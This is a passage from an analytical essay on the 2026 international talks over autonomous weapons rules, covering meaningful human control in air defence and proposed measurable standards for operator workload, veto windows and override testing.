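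Predictability and reliability were among the most useful of the lost terms for engineers, because engineers can measure both. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged states to keep them, arguing that these requirements help implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The July draft also called for testing in realistic and variable conditions.

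Two provisions in the draft were directly relevant to overrides. One would ensure that only a human could change a weapon's target and mission parameters, and the other required that the weapon could be deactivated or neutralised. Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended keeping both. Its later account of the provisions that states removed doesn't include the second, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it survived.

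If states applied the first strictly, a drone like the one in the Swedish demonstration, which can switch to a higher-ranked target by itself, might need a person's permission to do so. Before the adoption, Turkey put on record that it reads the related paragraph as allowing autonomous functions within limits that a human has already authorised. Under that reading, the drone could switch targets without further permission as long as each one met the criteria set before launch.

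### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members had to decide in November whether to turn these elements into a treaty. By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority can't start negotiations by itself.

The Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

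Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately, and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution the month before. The conference created no new obligations for weapon designers, and these talks are unlikely to produce any before late 2028.

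### Meaningful control and appropriate judgement

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control. It argues that weapons which select and engage targets without human intervention raise legal, ethical, accountability and security concerns. The accountability argument is perhaps the easiest to apply to air defence. The law places duties on people and states, but if a weapon selects the wrong aircraft, the weapon's crew, commander and manufacturer can blame each other.

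The United States holds that the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it argued that no single level of judgement suits every case, and that judgement doesn't require manual control of the weapon. Turkey took a similar view before the 2026 adoption, saying the text's references to control don't require "constant direct human control". The United States and Russia also opposed a binding agreement at the Review Conference, according to Yeni Şafak.

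The possibility of a mass missile attack supports the American position, at least against a rule that a person must approve every shot. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation made this point about a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It argued that when threats arrive in seconds, a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. In the earlier example, a crew that had to approve each engagement had time to check only half of its targets, which left 49 of 98 missiles unopposed.

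But supporters of meaningful control can accept some shots without human approval. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Under these rules, a battery could still shoot down missiles automatically. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in 2026 for keeping people on the loop, which would also let the battery fire at missiles its crew had no time to check. The two sides probably disagree less about mass missile attacks than their slogans suggest.

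Each position has more trouble when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The American standard allows a commander to choose semi-automatic mode but doesn't require it. In 2003 the Army and the Air Force disagreed about whether automatic engagement was appropriate. The directive requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's surroundings, mainly to decide whether the weapon needs more tests. It doesn't specify when a commander should change the mode in response to a change in air traffic.

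The ICRC's limit on targets works only if the system identifies them correctly. The system labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, which is a military object by nature, so a battery that followed the limit would still have fired. People on the loop can object, but any mistake they don't check goes ahead. A rule requiring consent would have stopped the launchers near Karbala from firing by themselves, but a person may well have consented to the shot that killed the Tornado's crew.

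In a 2021 study of air defence systems, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts concluded that automation had left crews with a role that was minimal but impossibly complex, since they had little to do until they had to judge the machine's decision within seconds. They argued that control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation around them, and can question the machine's choices. These conditions are more useful to a designer than the word "meaningful" alone because each can be tested. A crew that meets all three in a quiet exercise may still be unable to question the machine's choices during a mass attack.

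Hawley made a similar complaint about "positive human control". Nobody had defined the phrase, so it was easy to claim to have it. The same could happen with "meaningful" or "appropriate". I think Human Rights Watch is right that the current rules demand too little, but a treaty that required meaningful control without saying how to measure it would have changed little for the Tornado's crew.

### Three missing numbers

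None of these rules sets a maximum number of systems per operator, a minimum veto window or a required success rate for override tests. The Department of Defense's directive requires a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but states none. The Pentagon may have such figures in unpublished documents or in contracts for particular weapons. The UN experts' text, as participants describe it, consists of general duties, and removing its reference to reliability took it further from setting a testable figure.

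A fixed number of systems per operator would be easy to enforce. American rules for small commercial drones have long limited a pilot to one at a time, unless the regulator grants a waiver. For weapons, though, the same number could be too strict in one case and too lax in another, because operators in simulators managed 12 cruise missiles that needed little attention but struggled with four drones that needed more. It would make more sense to limit how many engagements one person has to check at once. If the veto window is *V* seconds and a proper check takes *s* seconds, the limit for targets that arrive together is

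*n* = *V*/*s*, rounded down.

With a 20-second window and ten-second checks, one person can supervise two simultaneous engagements, however many launchers are involved. If the window is shorter than one check, the person at the console cannot supervise any individual engagements and should not be described as doing so.

A minimum veto window in seconds would not be enough. Ten seconds may be plenty for an operator who has a list of friendly flights but far too little for one who has to telephone for it. An enemy can also shorten the window by flying lower or faster. No rule can prevent that, but a rule could require commanders to calculate the window for each kind of threat and to know when it becomes too short for a check.

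A success rate would be easier to require, such as a rule that crews must stop at least 90 percent of wrong engagements. Testers could surprise each of 29 crews once with a simulator that labels a friendly aircraft as a missile. If every crew stopped the engagement in time, the testers could be 95 percent confident that crews like these meet the standard. If one crew failed, they would need 46 crews in total, with no other failures. A 99 percent standard would take 299 crews without a failure, which is more than most armies could find. Each crew can provide only one valid result, because after the first surprise it will be watching for another.

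The test would have to include both the people and the equipment. Suppose the operator has time to check half of the engagements and recognises 80 percent of the wrong ones she checks. Her command gets through 99 percent of the time, and the stop mechanism works 99.9 percent of the time. The chance of stopping a wrong engagement is then

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.396,

or about 40 percent. Even a perfect link and a perfect stop mechanism would raise this only to 40 percent exactly, while giving her time to check every engagement would double it to about 79 percent.
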